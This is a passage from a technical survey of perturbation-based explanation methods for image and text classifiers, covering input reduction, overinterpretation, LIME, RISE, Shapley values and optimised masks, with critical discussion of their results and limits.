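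Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by training the models further to spread their probabilities evenly on reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, but the average reduced question in SQuAD grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. In one example, the reduced question changed from "did" to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. This suggests that the sufficient subsets depend heavily on how a model handles fragments, though the extra training may also have changed how it processes whole questions without changing its accuracy. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019), which applied input reduction to the language model BERT, repeats their warning that the method works only if a model's confidence is meaningful on unfamiliar inputs.

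The reduced inputs contain more information than they appear to, though. The model receives the word "did" together with a paragraph about what Tesla did with the money. Some reduced sentences also seem to reflect patterns in the data. Feng and colleagues gave 150 of them from SNLI to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. They cite earlier work showing that the second sentences in SNLI contain accidental clues that a model can learn to use to guess the label without the first sentence.

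### Five percent of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in image classifiers. They define *overinterpretation* as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16). With a threshold of 0.99, the average sufficient subset contained only 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels. These subsets look like a few coloured dots on a plain background.

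Carter and colleagues next kept a fixed 5% of each image, about 51 pixels, choosing those that the search would have removed last. They set all other pixels to zero, which is the average colour after normalisation. They tested the original networks on the resulting images, then trained new networks from scratch on such images. As a control, they did the same with 5% of pixels chosen at random.

| Accuracy on test images (%) | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
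|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, whole images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Original network, 5% chosen by the search | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Original network, 5% random | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| New network trained and tested on the chosen 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| New network trained and tested on a random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The search was designed to preserve whatever the network had predicted for each image, so wherever it succeeds, a correct answer stays correct. The results in the second row are therefore less surprising than they look. It is more surprising that the average confidence was slightly higher on the 5% subsets than on the whole images, by 0.035, 0.016 and 0.012 for the three networks.

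The subsets also worked well only for the network used to select them. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, reached only 25.8% on those subsets. A ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Random guessing would give 10%.

Four volunteers did even worse when they classified 100 images that the networks had got right with at least 99% confidence. They were correct 19.2% of the time when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them, compared with about 94% for people looking at whole CIFAR-10 images. However, the volunteers had no practice on masked images, and practice can help a lot. Networks that scored 10% on random pixels scored over 50% after training on them (last row of the table).

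### Borders in ImageNet

The ordinary search is too slow for ImageNet photographs, because finding a single subset in a 299 × 299 pixel image would take about 4 billion runs of the classifier. Carter and colleagues therefore used derivatives to estimate how masking each remaining pixel would affect the score, and at every step removed the 100 pixels whose masking should leave the score highest. This took about 900 steps, or one to two minutes for a batch of 32 images. The resulting subsets always reach the threshold but may be larger than those from the ordinary search.

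Carter and colleagues applied this shortcut to Inception v3, a convolutional network, with a threshold of 0.9. The average subset covered 9.1% of the image, and much of it lay away from the object. The subset for a pizza traced the plate and the table, the one for a giant panda included bamboo, and the one for a traffic light consisted of pixels in the sky. Across 1,000 images, the chosen pixels were concentrated along the borders. They concluded that the network "relies heavily on image backgrounds".

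The supplement to their paper gives reasons to doubt this. On CIFAR-10, the pixels chosen for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge, but when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, the cluster moved to the centre. They also ran the derivative-based search on CIFAR-10, and its maps were more concentrated at the edges than those of the full search. The search may therefore be part of the reason the ImageNet pixels lie near the borders. Carter and colleagues reply that every subset has passed the threshold, so each map correctly shows pixels that suffice. That is true, but if the search algorithm determines which of many sufficient subsets it finds, the subset's location is weak evidence about where the network gets its information from in an ordinary photograph.

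### Evidence or trigger?

The networks may use these scattered pixels when they classify whole images. Alternatively, the search may construct unusual inputs that happen to trigger a confident answer, while the networks classify ordinary photographs using other features.

The search method makes the second possibility a serious one. At every step it picks the removal that leaves the highest score, so it raises the score whenever some removal can. It does this over half a million evaluations, and there are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) notes that optimising an input without constraints inevitably leads to inputs unlike any natural image. Iterative removal is more constrained, because it leaves the pixels it keeps unaltered. Carter and colleagues stress this difference from adversarial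 examples, which are images that someone has modified to fool a classifier, but removing pixels also modifies the image, and the search selects which pixels to remove.

The failure to transfer fits both possibilities. Carter and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 contains many patterns that predict the class, and that each network happens to learn different ones. Triggers specific to one network's weights would also fail on other networks.

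Their main argument for the first possibility is the retraining experiment. If the subsets merely exploited one network's overconfidence, a new network could not learn from them how to classify new images, yet the new networks reached 92.5% to 95.0%. This shows that the chosen pixels have a regular relation to the classes that carries over from training images to test images, but the selection itself could have created that relation.

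Results in the supplement suggest that much of the accuracy came from the selection of pixels. Carter and colleagues trained a ResNet20 on pixels chosen by a ResNet18, and it reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a ResNet20 trained on whole images. On test images with added blur, noise and other corruptions, the gap widened to 75.1% against 69.4%, and the ResNet18 itself scored almost exactly 75.1% on those pixels. The 51 selected pixels can hardly contain more information about an image than all 1,024, so it is more likely that the choice of pixels reveals the ResNet18's prediction. If the ResNet18's search tends to leave blue pixels near the top for "airplane" and brown ones in the middle for "deer", a new network can learn that pattern and use it to infer the prediction. Carter and colleagues guided the search by the predicted class rather than the true one, but for this network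 the two agree about 95% of the time.

The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. A new Inception v3 trained on the chosen 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original on whole images. Training on a random 10% still gave 64.5%, so a tenth of the pixels is enough for fairly good classification even without selection. When the correct class only had to be among the network's five best guesses, the random pixels did slightly better than the chosen ones (85.4% against 83.7%).

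Carter and colleagues also tested the retrained CIFAR-10 networks on whole images, where they scored between 21% and 42%. They warn against reading much into this, because whole images are off-distribution for a network that has seen only dots, and because it may have learned different features from the original. The second point applies equally to the high scores: what a new network can learn from these pixels doesn't reveal what the old one was using. (Retraining has the same limitation as a general test of attribution maps.)

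A more direct test would be to change only the chosen pixels in the whole photograph. If the score fell, the network would causally rely on those pixels. If it didn't, they could still be one of several redundant pieces of evidence, as in the OR version, and testing this would require removing the other subsets too. The 2018 definition includes a similar step, because the score must drop below the threshold once the whole collection is masked. But Carter and colleagues searched for only one subset per image on CIFAR-10. And with a threshold of 0.99, a drop from 0.995 to 0.98 would have been enough to complete a collection, even though the decision stays the same.

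On balance, the second possibility explains the CIFAR-10 dots better. The first is more plausible when a subset is recognisable and there is an independent reason to expect it, as with the DNA patterns or the bamboo that often appears in photographs of pandas.

### Minimal subsets in newer networks

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared minimal sufficient pixel sets in 15 ImageNet classifiers, including large vision transformers. Their program, ReX, covers different combinations of image regions, subdivides the regions that preserve the decision, and repeats this from many random starting points to rank the pixels. It then restores pixels to a blank image in order of rank until the original class comes out on top. (Other recent work, such as *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), optimises a mask instead of adding or removing pixels.)

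The sets averaged 5.4% of the image for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and 23.9% for Inception V3. Their locations also differed. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the sets from the best networks of the five families overlapped by only 0.14 to 0.30. The low agreement found in 2020 was therefore not limited to tiny images or older networks. The border pixels, however, may have come from the search method, since Kelly and colleagues report that ReX's sets almost always lie on the object or overlap it.

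Kelly and colleagues give two explanations for the small sets. Large networks may be "myopic" and use very little of the image, or they may be better at classifying images that are mostly blank. These are close to the two possibilities for CIFAR-10, and the sizes alone don't show which is right. A result from Carter and colleagues complicates the second explanation. When they trained networks on images with a random 20% of the pixels missing, which should make missing pixels easier to handle, the sufficient subsets became larger.

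The two studies also disagree about whether misclassified images have smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. Carter and colleagues found that they did on CIFAR-10, at every threshold tested. Kelly and colleagues found that they were larger on ImageNet, by 2.6% of the image area after allowing for differences between networks. The studies used different images, networks and search methods, and Carter and colleagues required a minimum confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the class keep the highest score. Kelly and colleagues propose using subset size to flag decisions that may be wrong, but until someone explains the disagreement, it's unclear whether an unusually small subset makes an error more or less likely.

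## Averaging over many random masks, 2016 to 2020

Iterative removal covers regions in a single sequence, and the region it ends with depends on that sequence. From 2016, researchers instead covered random combinations of regions, hundreds or thousands per image, and scored each region on all the results. They did this because one region can substitute for another or depend on it, so its effect varies with what else is visible.

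Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, demonstrated the problem on classifiers simple enough to show which words they used. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to judge product reviews, and limited each classifier to at most ten words per review. A procedure that removed the most influential word, then the next, did badly on the decision trees, because changing one word often had no effect on the prediction. Their method, LIME, recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers used.

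Even a coarse division of an image into 49 segments gives 2^49 combinations of masked and unmasked segments, about 563 trillion. Testing them all is impossible, so all the methods below work from a sample.

### LIME: a linear model of one decision

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It approximates the classifier with a much simpler model that only has to be accurate for variations of a single input. For an image, the procedure is:

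1. Cut the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, known as super-pixels.
2. Pick a random number of segments to keep, choose that many at random, and grey out the rest.
3. Run the classifier and note the class score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then fit a linear model that predicts the score from which segments were visible.

The linear model has the form

g(z) = b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_d z_d

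where z_i is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The slope a_i is the segment's importance. The fit minimises the sum, over all samples, of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's score and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the sample gets less like the original image. Ribeiro and colleagues used π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. They also limited the model to ten segments, so that a person could take in the result.

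In one example, Google's Inception network classified an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME traced the mistake to the fretboard. To test whether LIME can also expose reliance on a background, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. A small sliding patch could easily have missed the snow's influence. The researchers showed 27 people ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the 27 said they trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, that number fell to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

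LIME can only find evidence located in particular segments. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a decision that no list of visible and hidden segments can explain.

### RISE: the average score while a pixel is visible

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did without both the segments and the linear model. They defined a pixel's importance as the average class score over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. With N masks m₁ to m_N, the estimate for a pixel is

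importance = 1/(p × N) × the sum over all masks of (class score under mask i) × (value of mask i at the pixel)

where p is the average mask value, 0.5 in their experiments.

Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell is kept or removed with equal probability. The program enlarges the grid to 256 × 256 pixels, with gradual transitions between cells to avoid adding sharp edges to the image, then cuts out a 224 × 224 piece at a random offset. Using large cells allows far fewer possible masks than masking every pixel independently, so a good estimate needs fewer samples.

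In a photograph of several white sheep and a black one, ResNet50 detected both "sheep" and "cow". The RISE maps showed that the network classified only the white sheep as sheep and classified the black one as a cow.

In a RISE map, a pixel that doesn't affect the classifier's output gets the average score over all masks, which may be well above zero, so only differences within a map are meaningful.

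### Shapley values: averaging over orders of arrival

A third approach comes from cooperative game theory, where in 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are image regions and the earnings are the class score. The method starts with every region covered and uncovers them one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in score. A region's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders of uncovering.

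Many orders place the same regions before region i, so the average can also be written as a sum over sets. If v(S) is the class score when only the regions in S are visible, and there are d regions in total, then

φ_i = the sum over all sets S without i of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued for Shapley values on the basis of three properties. First, the values add up to the difference between the score for the full input and the score with everything removed. Second, they are consistent, meaning that if a classifier changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other regions, that region's value does not fall. Third, regions that are already missing get a value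 of zero. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual weights violate at least one of the first two.

They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one drops the limit on the number of segments and uses the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

where s is the number of visible regions and C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose them. This is *KernelSHAP*. With 49 segments, all the masks with one visible segment have a combined weight of 1. The 63 trillion masks with 24 visible segments have a combined weight of only 0.08. The weight is infinite for the untouched image and for the fully covered one, which forces the linear model to match both exactly.

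### Why OR and AND get the same values

In the two-region example there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is easy to calculate.

| Credit for region A | OR version | AND version |
|---|---|---|
| A uncovered first | 0.8 | 0 |
| A uncovered second | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Region B gets the same values. For the OR version this is a clear improvement on occlusion, which gives both regions zero. But the average doesn't show whether either region was necessary. Covering the bear changes nothing in the OR version, while in the other version it undoes the decision. Any rule with the same basic properties has this problem, because if A and B play identical roles and their values must add up to 0.8, each has to get 0.4.

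An unweighted linear fit to the four possible images gives the same slopes:

- OR version: g = 0.3 + 0.4 × A + 0.4 × B
- AND version: g = −0.1 + 0.4 × A + 0.4 × B

Both models are wrong by 0.2 for every image, but in opposite directions. For the intact image, the OR model predicts 1.1 and the AND model 0.7, when the true score is 0.9. The errors therefore contain the information missing from the slopes, but an attribution map shows only the slopes. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested also reporting how well the linear model fits.

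In RISE, A and B each get 0.9 in the OR version and 0.5 in the AND version. An irrelevant third region would get 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, so A and B score 0.2 higher than the background in both. If each map's colours span its own range of values, the two maps look the same.

LIME gives more weight to samples close to the original, which separates the two versions. Suppose the intact image has weight 1, an image with one region covered 0.5, and the fully covered image 0.25. The slopes are then 0.27 for OR and 0.53 for AND. The more strongly the weights favour the original, the closer the slopes come to the occlusion results of 0 and 0.8. The slopes therefore depend on the width of the weighting function, which the user chooses. A reader who sees 0.27 also can't tell whether the region has little effect or another region can substitute for it.

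### Interaction scores

The direct remedy is to report a separate number for the pair:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction score is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 in the OR version and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8 in the AND version. A negative score means that the regions can replace each other, and a positive score means that each region depends on the other for its effect. With two regions, a region's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half the interaction score, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 under OR and 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 under AND.

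Shapley values can hide strong interactions between features, as in an example from Lundberg and Lee's user study. A "sickness score" is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom gets a Shapley value of 1. A reader couldn't guess from these values that curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, but could from the interaction of −8. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit between the symptoms, and the most common answer agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME. This supports Shapley values as a fair division, but the study didn't test whether people could use them to predict what happens when a symptom disappears.

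Interactions also depend on which score is measured. Suppose each of two regions adds 3 to a logit that starts at −2.2, regardless of the other. The interaction is zero for the logit, but the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.69 with either region alone and to 0.98 with both, an interaction of −0.30. The regions look partly redundant only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

With more than two regions, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are visible, so it also has to be averaged over masks of the other regions. An image with 49 segments has 1,176 pairs, and fitting a linear model with an intercept and a term for each segment and each pair requires at least 1,226 masks. The model still leaves out interactions among the 18,424 triples.

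### Three choices behind 26 methods

All these procedures fit the three-choice framework of Covert and colleagues, although they look quite different in the original papers. The methods in the table all explain the score of one class for one image, so they differ only in how they remove a part and how they summarise the results.

| Method | What replaces a removed part | How the results are summarised |
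|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | Zeros | Loss when one region is removed |
| Zintgraf and colleagues' refinement | Values likely given the neighbouring pixels | Loss when one region is removed |
| Minimal scene images | Neighbouring pixels, extended inwards | Small set that keeps the score high |
| LIME | A default such as grey | Slopes of a linear model |
| RISE | Zeros | Average score while the region is visible |
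| KernelSHAP | Values from other inputs | Shapley values |

Sliding occlusion and RISE thus differ only in how they summarize each feature's influence. Covert and colleagues combined such design choices in other ways to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

They also showed that a linear fit can reproduce several of the other summaries. If the fit gives weight only to the intact image and the images with one region removed, its slopes are the losses that occlusion measures. If it weights all masks equally, the slopes are *Banzhaf values*, which come from the study of voting power. A region's Banzhaf value is the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. With two regions it equals the Shapley value, but with three it may not. If a classifier's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 only when all three regions are visible, each region has a Shapley value of 0.27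 but a Banzhaf value of 0.2, so the Banzhaf values add up to 0.6 rather than the full increase of 0.8.

Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary because it takes all combinations into account and divides the whole score. The OR and AND versions show that such a division can still leave out how the regions interact.

### Sample counts, cost and noise

The number of model evaluations in occlusion is proportional to the number of regions, d. Computing Shapley values, RISE maps or LIME fits exactly generally requires evaluating all 2^d combinations of regions, so everyone who uses these methods on images accepts some sampling error.

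In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction by Inception took about ten minutes. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The sliding window they compared against, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, has only 441 positions. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain classifications of handwritten digits with KernelSHAP and LIME.

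Because the masks are random, two runs on the same image give different maps. Petsiuk and colleagues repeated their evaluation three times and found little variation. On ResNet50, RISE's average score in a test that deletes pixels in order of importance was 0.1076 ± 0.0005, compared with 0.1217 for LIME and 0.1421 for the sliding window (lower is better). But an average over many images can be stable even if the individual maps vary between runs. Petsiuk and colleagues also report that RISE maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, nevertheless describes RISE maps as "noise-free".

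Some of the noise comes from the formula, which divides by the expected number of masks that leave a pixel visible instead of the actual number. If a classifier returned 0.5 for every image, its map would still be slightly uneven, because some pixels would happen to be visible more often than others. Halving this noise takes four times as many masks.

Regression estimates Shapley values more accurately than averaging over random orders with the same number of samples. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reported this for decision trees with 10 and 100 input features. Lundberg and Lee made the same comparison with 200 repeated estimates at each sample size. LIME's estimates could differ considerably from the Shapley values, and extra samples can't remove a difference caused by how LIME weights them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns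 that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

One way to reduce the computation per explanation is to train a second network that predicts the explanation in a single run. Dabkowski and Gal had already trained a network to predict masks, and Covert and colleagues expected more methods to use this approach. The second network must first be trained, which takes computation, and it can make mistakes of its own.

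### Segmentation, smoothing and the choice of formula

Papers that introduce a new method usually compare complete procedures, so a better result could come from the formula, the shape of the segments or the number of masks. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied these parts separately, testing over 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). This took almost a billion network runs.

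Pihlgren and Främling divided each image into either a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 segments that group pixels by colour and position. The resulting maps gave every pixel in a segment the same value or smoothed the values across segment borders. They then covered each image step by step, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and averaged the class score over each run. The table gives the first average minus the second in percentage points, so higher is better.

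| Segments and map | Average loss when hidden | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one value per segment | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Grid, smoothed | 16.3 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Image-based, one value per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Image-based, smoothed | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Changing the formula within a row makes a difference of at most 1.4 points. Changing the segments and smoothing the map adds 2.7 to 3.8 points, depending on the formula.

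The choice of masks mattered even more. Covering one segment at a time, as occlusion does, scored 13.3 with every formula, while thousands of random masks scored between 24.0 and 25.8. This is good evidence that removing segments in combination provides information that removing them one at a time does not, although a test that covers many pixels at once may favour methods that do the same.

The formulas agree partly for mathematical reasons. Pihlgren and Främling used a version of LIME without proximity weights, so its slopes approach Banzhaf values as the number of random masks grows. Banzhaf values rank the segments in the same order as the RISE average and the average loss, so three of the four columns would be identical if every possible mask were used. The paper's KernelSHAP also differs from the standard one, because the regression as written applies the weights to the scores and the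 segments but not to the constant term. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about LIME or KernelSHAP as people normally use them.

The formula did matter with few masks. With 50 random masks, RISE and the average loss scored 16.0, while LIME and KernelSHAP scored 6.8. A linear model of 49 segments has 50 unknowns, so 50 masks barely determine it. With 400 masks, all four formulas scored between 22.3 and 24.1, and using ten or twenty times as many masks added less than 3 points.

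## Finding the smallest decisive region by optimisation, 2017 to 2019

Random masks use the classifier inefficiently because the result for one mask has no influence on the choice of the next. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi instead treated the mask as a set of adjustable numbers and used *gradient descent* to search for the smallest region that decides the class score. At each step, the program computes how a tiny change in each mask value would affect the result, then adjusts all the values slightly to improve it.

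The optimisation ran for 300 steps per image, compared with the 5,000 samples the paper cites for LIME, and the resulting region could have almost any shape. The search also adjusts all locations together, unlike greedy segment removal, so it can find regions that matter only in combination. But it needs the classifier's derivatives, which occlusion and LIME do not.

### Deletion and preservation

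Fong and Vedaldi tried the three common fillings (a constant colour, random noise and blur) and used blur for most of their results. With blur, the mask value controls how strongly each pixel is blurred, from no blur at 1 to a heavy blur (a standard deviation of 10 pixels) at 0.

Their *deletion objective* looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score. The program minimises

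λ × (amount removed) + (class score of the perturbed image)

The amount removed is the sum of 1 − m over all pixels, where m is the mask value. The weight λ sets the penalty per pixel removed. Without this penalty, the program could blur the whole photograph.

The *preservation objective* looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. Here the program minimises

λ × (amount kept) − (class score of the perturbed image)

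where the amount kept is the sum of m, and the minus sign rewards a high score.

Suppose that in the two-region example, λ makes each region cost 0.1. The objectives then have these values (lower is better):

| Left visible | Deletion, OR | Deletion, AND | Preservation, OR | Preservation, AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| One region | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

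Deletion removes both regions in the OR version and only one in the AND version. Preservation keeps one region in the OR version and both in the AND version. Computing both masks can therefore distinguish the two classifiers, and can also identify one that ignores both regions, because both masks would be empty. A single mask is easier to misread. If deletion removes only the bear in the AND version, a reader may conclude that the snow is irrelevant, although removing the snow instead would have worked just as well.

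The result also depends on the penalty for removing each region. If the penalty were 0.5, removing both regions in the OR version would give 1.1, which is worse than leaving the image alone, so the program would remove nothing.

Even with a well-chosen penalty on the area removed, gradient descent may not find the best mask. In the OR version, it could stall if it started from the intact photograph, because removing a little of either region changes nothing. Fong and Vedaldi instead started from a blurred circle in the centre of the image, just large enough to achieve 99% of the effect of blurring everything. This avoids starting where small changes to the mask have no effect, though it may favour the middle of the image.

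### Masks that break the network

An unconstrained optimiser often lowers the score without removing any evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask formed structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, which used a constant replacement colour, the mask added sharp-edged shapes to the sky but left the pole that it should have deleted.

This can happen because mask values between 0 and 1 can add a faint pattern to the image. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the replacement is a grey of 128, a mask value of 0.97 changes the pixel to about 198. Nobody would notice that change, but tens of thousands like it can add up to an adversarial example. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that barely altered a photograph of a tabby cat but stopped the classifier from recognising the cat. Such a mask scores very well on the deletion objective because it removes almost nothing and sharply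 lowers the class score.

Blurring limits the new patterns that the optimiser can create. In a clear sky, for example, the blurred copy is nearly identical to the original, so mixing the two cannot create a new pattern there.

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether an optimised mask could make a network predict a class with no visible evidence in the picture. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they started from a blank grey image and revealed parts of the photograph through the mask, without penalising the mask's area. The optimisation succeeded for every photograph on all four networks tested (VGG16, AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet). In one case, a masked photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, was classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. A high score under an unrestricted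 mask therefore does not show that the mask has found anything relevant.

Fong and Vedaldi restricted the mask in three ways:

- *Jitter.* The program shifts the image by 0 to 3 pixels at random and minimises the average score over the shifts. A pattern that works only in perfect alignment with the image then loses its effect.
- *Low resolution.* The program optimises a 28 × 28 grid and enlarges it with blurring. This leaves 784 adjustable values instead of about 50,000 for a 224-pixel image.
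- *A smoothness penalty.* The program adds a cost for differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the third power. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 costs 1, while ten steps of 0.1 cost only 0.01 in total.

The full deletion objective is then

λ₁ × (amount removed) + λ₂ × (roughness of the mask) + (average class score over the shifts)

To check that the masks no longer depended on fine detail, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further and rounded every value to 0 or 1. They applied the simplified masks to 5,000 photographs with all three replacements, although they had learned the masks using only blur. The scores fell quickly with each replacement. A mask of zeros and ones with simple outlines cannot contain a faint pattern, so this is good evidence that the location of the removed region caused the fall.

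### What a smooth mask leaves out

The restrictions also limit what a mask can reveal. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts are part of the network's behaviour, but they want to describe how it behaves under normal conditions, where finely tuned patterns almost never occur. In *NeuroMask*, Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) justify a similar penalty by arguing that an explanation should consist of objects and their parts so that people can understand it. That argument supports smooth masks but is unrelated to how the network works. If a network relied on scattered details, the penalty would merge them into one patch.

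The penalty prevents artefacts. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) compared masks for 500 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet18 and found that unrestricted masks created many artificial edges, while smooth ones created almost none.

Wagner and colleagues found a way to prevent them without requiring a smooth mask. They gave every pixel its own mask value in each colour channel and filtered the derivatives. The filter blocks changes that would make a unit respond more strongly than it did to the original photograph, or activate a unit that had been inactive. They reasoned that a partly removed image should contain no features that the whole image lacks. When they repeated the "limousine" test with the filter, the optimiser produced the absent class in 0.2% of cases for VGG16 and in none for the other three networks.

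The finer masks revealed a difference in colour that smooth masks, with a single value for all three colour channels, would have hidden. When VGG16 classified school buses, the preserved pixels were mostly yellow, while those for minivans traced edges with no consistent colour. Wagner and colleagues then tested the effect of colour without a mask, by swapping the colour channels of the whole photographs. Of 42 correctly classified school buses, 8.3% kept their label, compared with 83.3% of 21 minivans.

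A smooth mask therefore shows only that something inside the region contributes to the score, because blurring the region lowers the score. The mask's outline depends partly on the penalty, and some of what lies inside it may contribute nothing.

### Spoons, bumpers and eyes

In the best-known result of the 2017 experiments, GoogLeNet classified a photograph as "chocolate sauce", and the deletion mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi checked this by perturbing rectangles by hand, covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked at. The check shows that the spoon mattered in this photograph, but deletion doesn't test whether a spoon alone would be enough for "chocolate sauce".

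They ran the same kind of check on a map from contrastive excitation backprop, which traces the evidence for a class backwards through the network. The map highlighted the rear bumper of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not supporting the decision in the way the map implied. Blurring a rectangle chosen from the learned mask lowered the score sharply.

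In pictures of animals, the masks seemed to cover faces more than feet. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes, with known eye and foot positions. In every class, the masks removed more around the eyes than around the feet on average. The mask value, which is lower where more is removed, was 3.82 times higher at the feet than at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times higher for bison.

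This doesn't establish that feet matter less. If a network needs both the face and the feet, as in the AND version, removing the face is enough, so the feet stay uncovered. The method also favours faces because one compact patch can cover both eyes, while the feet are farther apart and would need more area or more edges. A fairer comparison would blur equal areas of face and feet and record the two losses.

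The learned masks did less well in the *pointing game*, which counts how often the highest point of a map lies on the named object. On about 20,000 photographs from the COCO collection, they scored 37.5%, compared with 44.5% for plain occlusion and 27.9% for always pointing at the centre. Occlusion with soft-edged blurred circles scored 45.4%, so the blur did not cause the masks' low score. Fong and Vedaldi attribute it to small objects, for which the area and smoothness terms prevented clear masks.

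They had not expected to do especially well at the pointing game, because deletion is designed to find the smallest important part of an image and may expose a misleading association. If a network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon, a map that correctly highlights the spoon counts as a miss. The pointing game therefore measures how well a method finds objects, which is only indirect evidence of what the classifier uses.

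### Fixing the area instead of the price

The choice of λ was still arbitrary. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that score, area and smoothness have no common unit. Different weights produce different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

They fixed the area instead and looked for the mask of that size with the highest class score. An *extremal perturbation* comes from repeating this for several sizes:

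1. Choose an area, such as 5% of the image.
2. Find the smooth mask of that area that preserves the highest class score.
3. Repeat for larger areas (10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%).
4. Report the smallest area at which the score reaches that of the untouched photograph.

To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros and two ones. A mask with six zeros and four values of 0.5 has the correct sum, but its squared differences from the target add up to 1, so the program penalises it. The penalty therefore pushes the mask towards zeros and ones as well as towards the right size. Fong and colleagues set the penalty's weight so high that its exact value hardly matters.

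"Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks" (2019) also replaced the smoothness penalty with a fixed limit. The method builds the mask from overlapping bumps with flat tops and sloping sides, and each pixel takes the value of the highest bump there, so no edge can be steeper than the side of a bump. Ordinary blurring would also smooth the mask, but it could lower values that should stay at 1.

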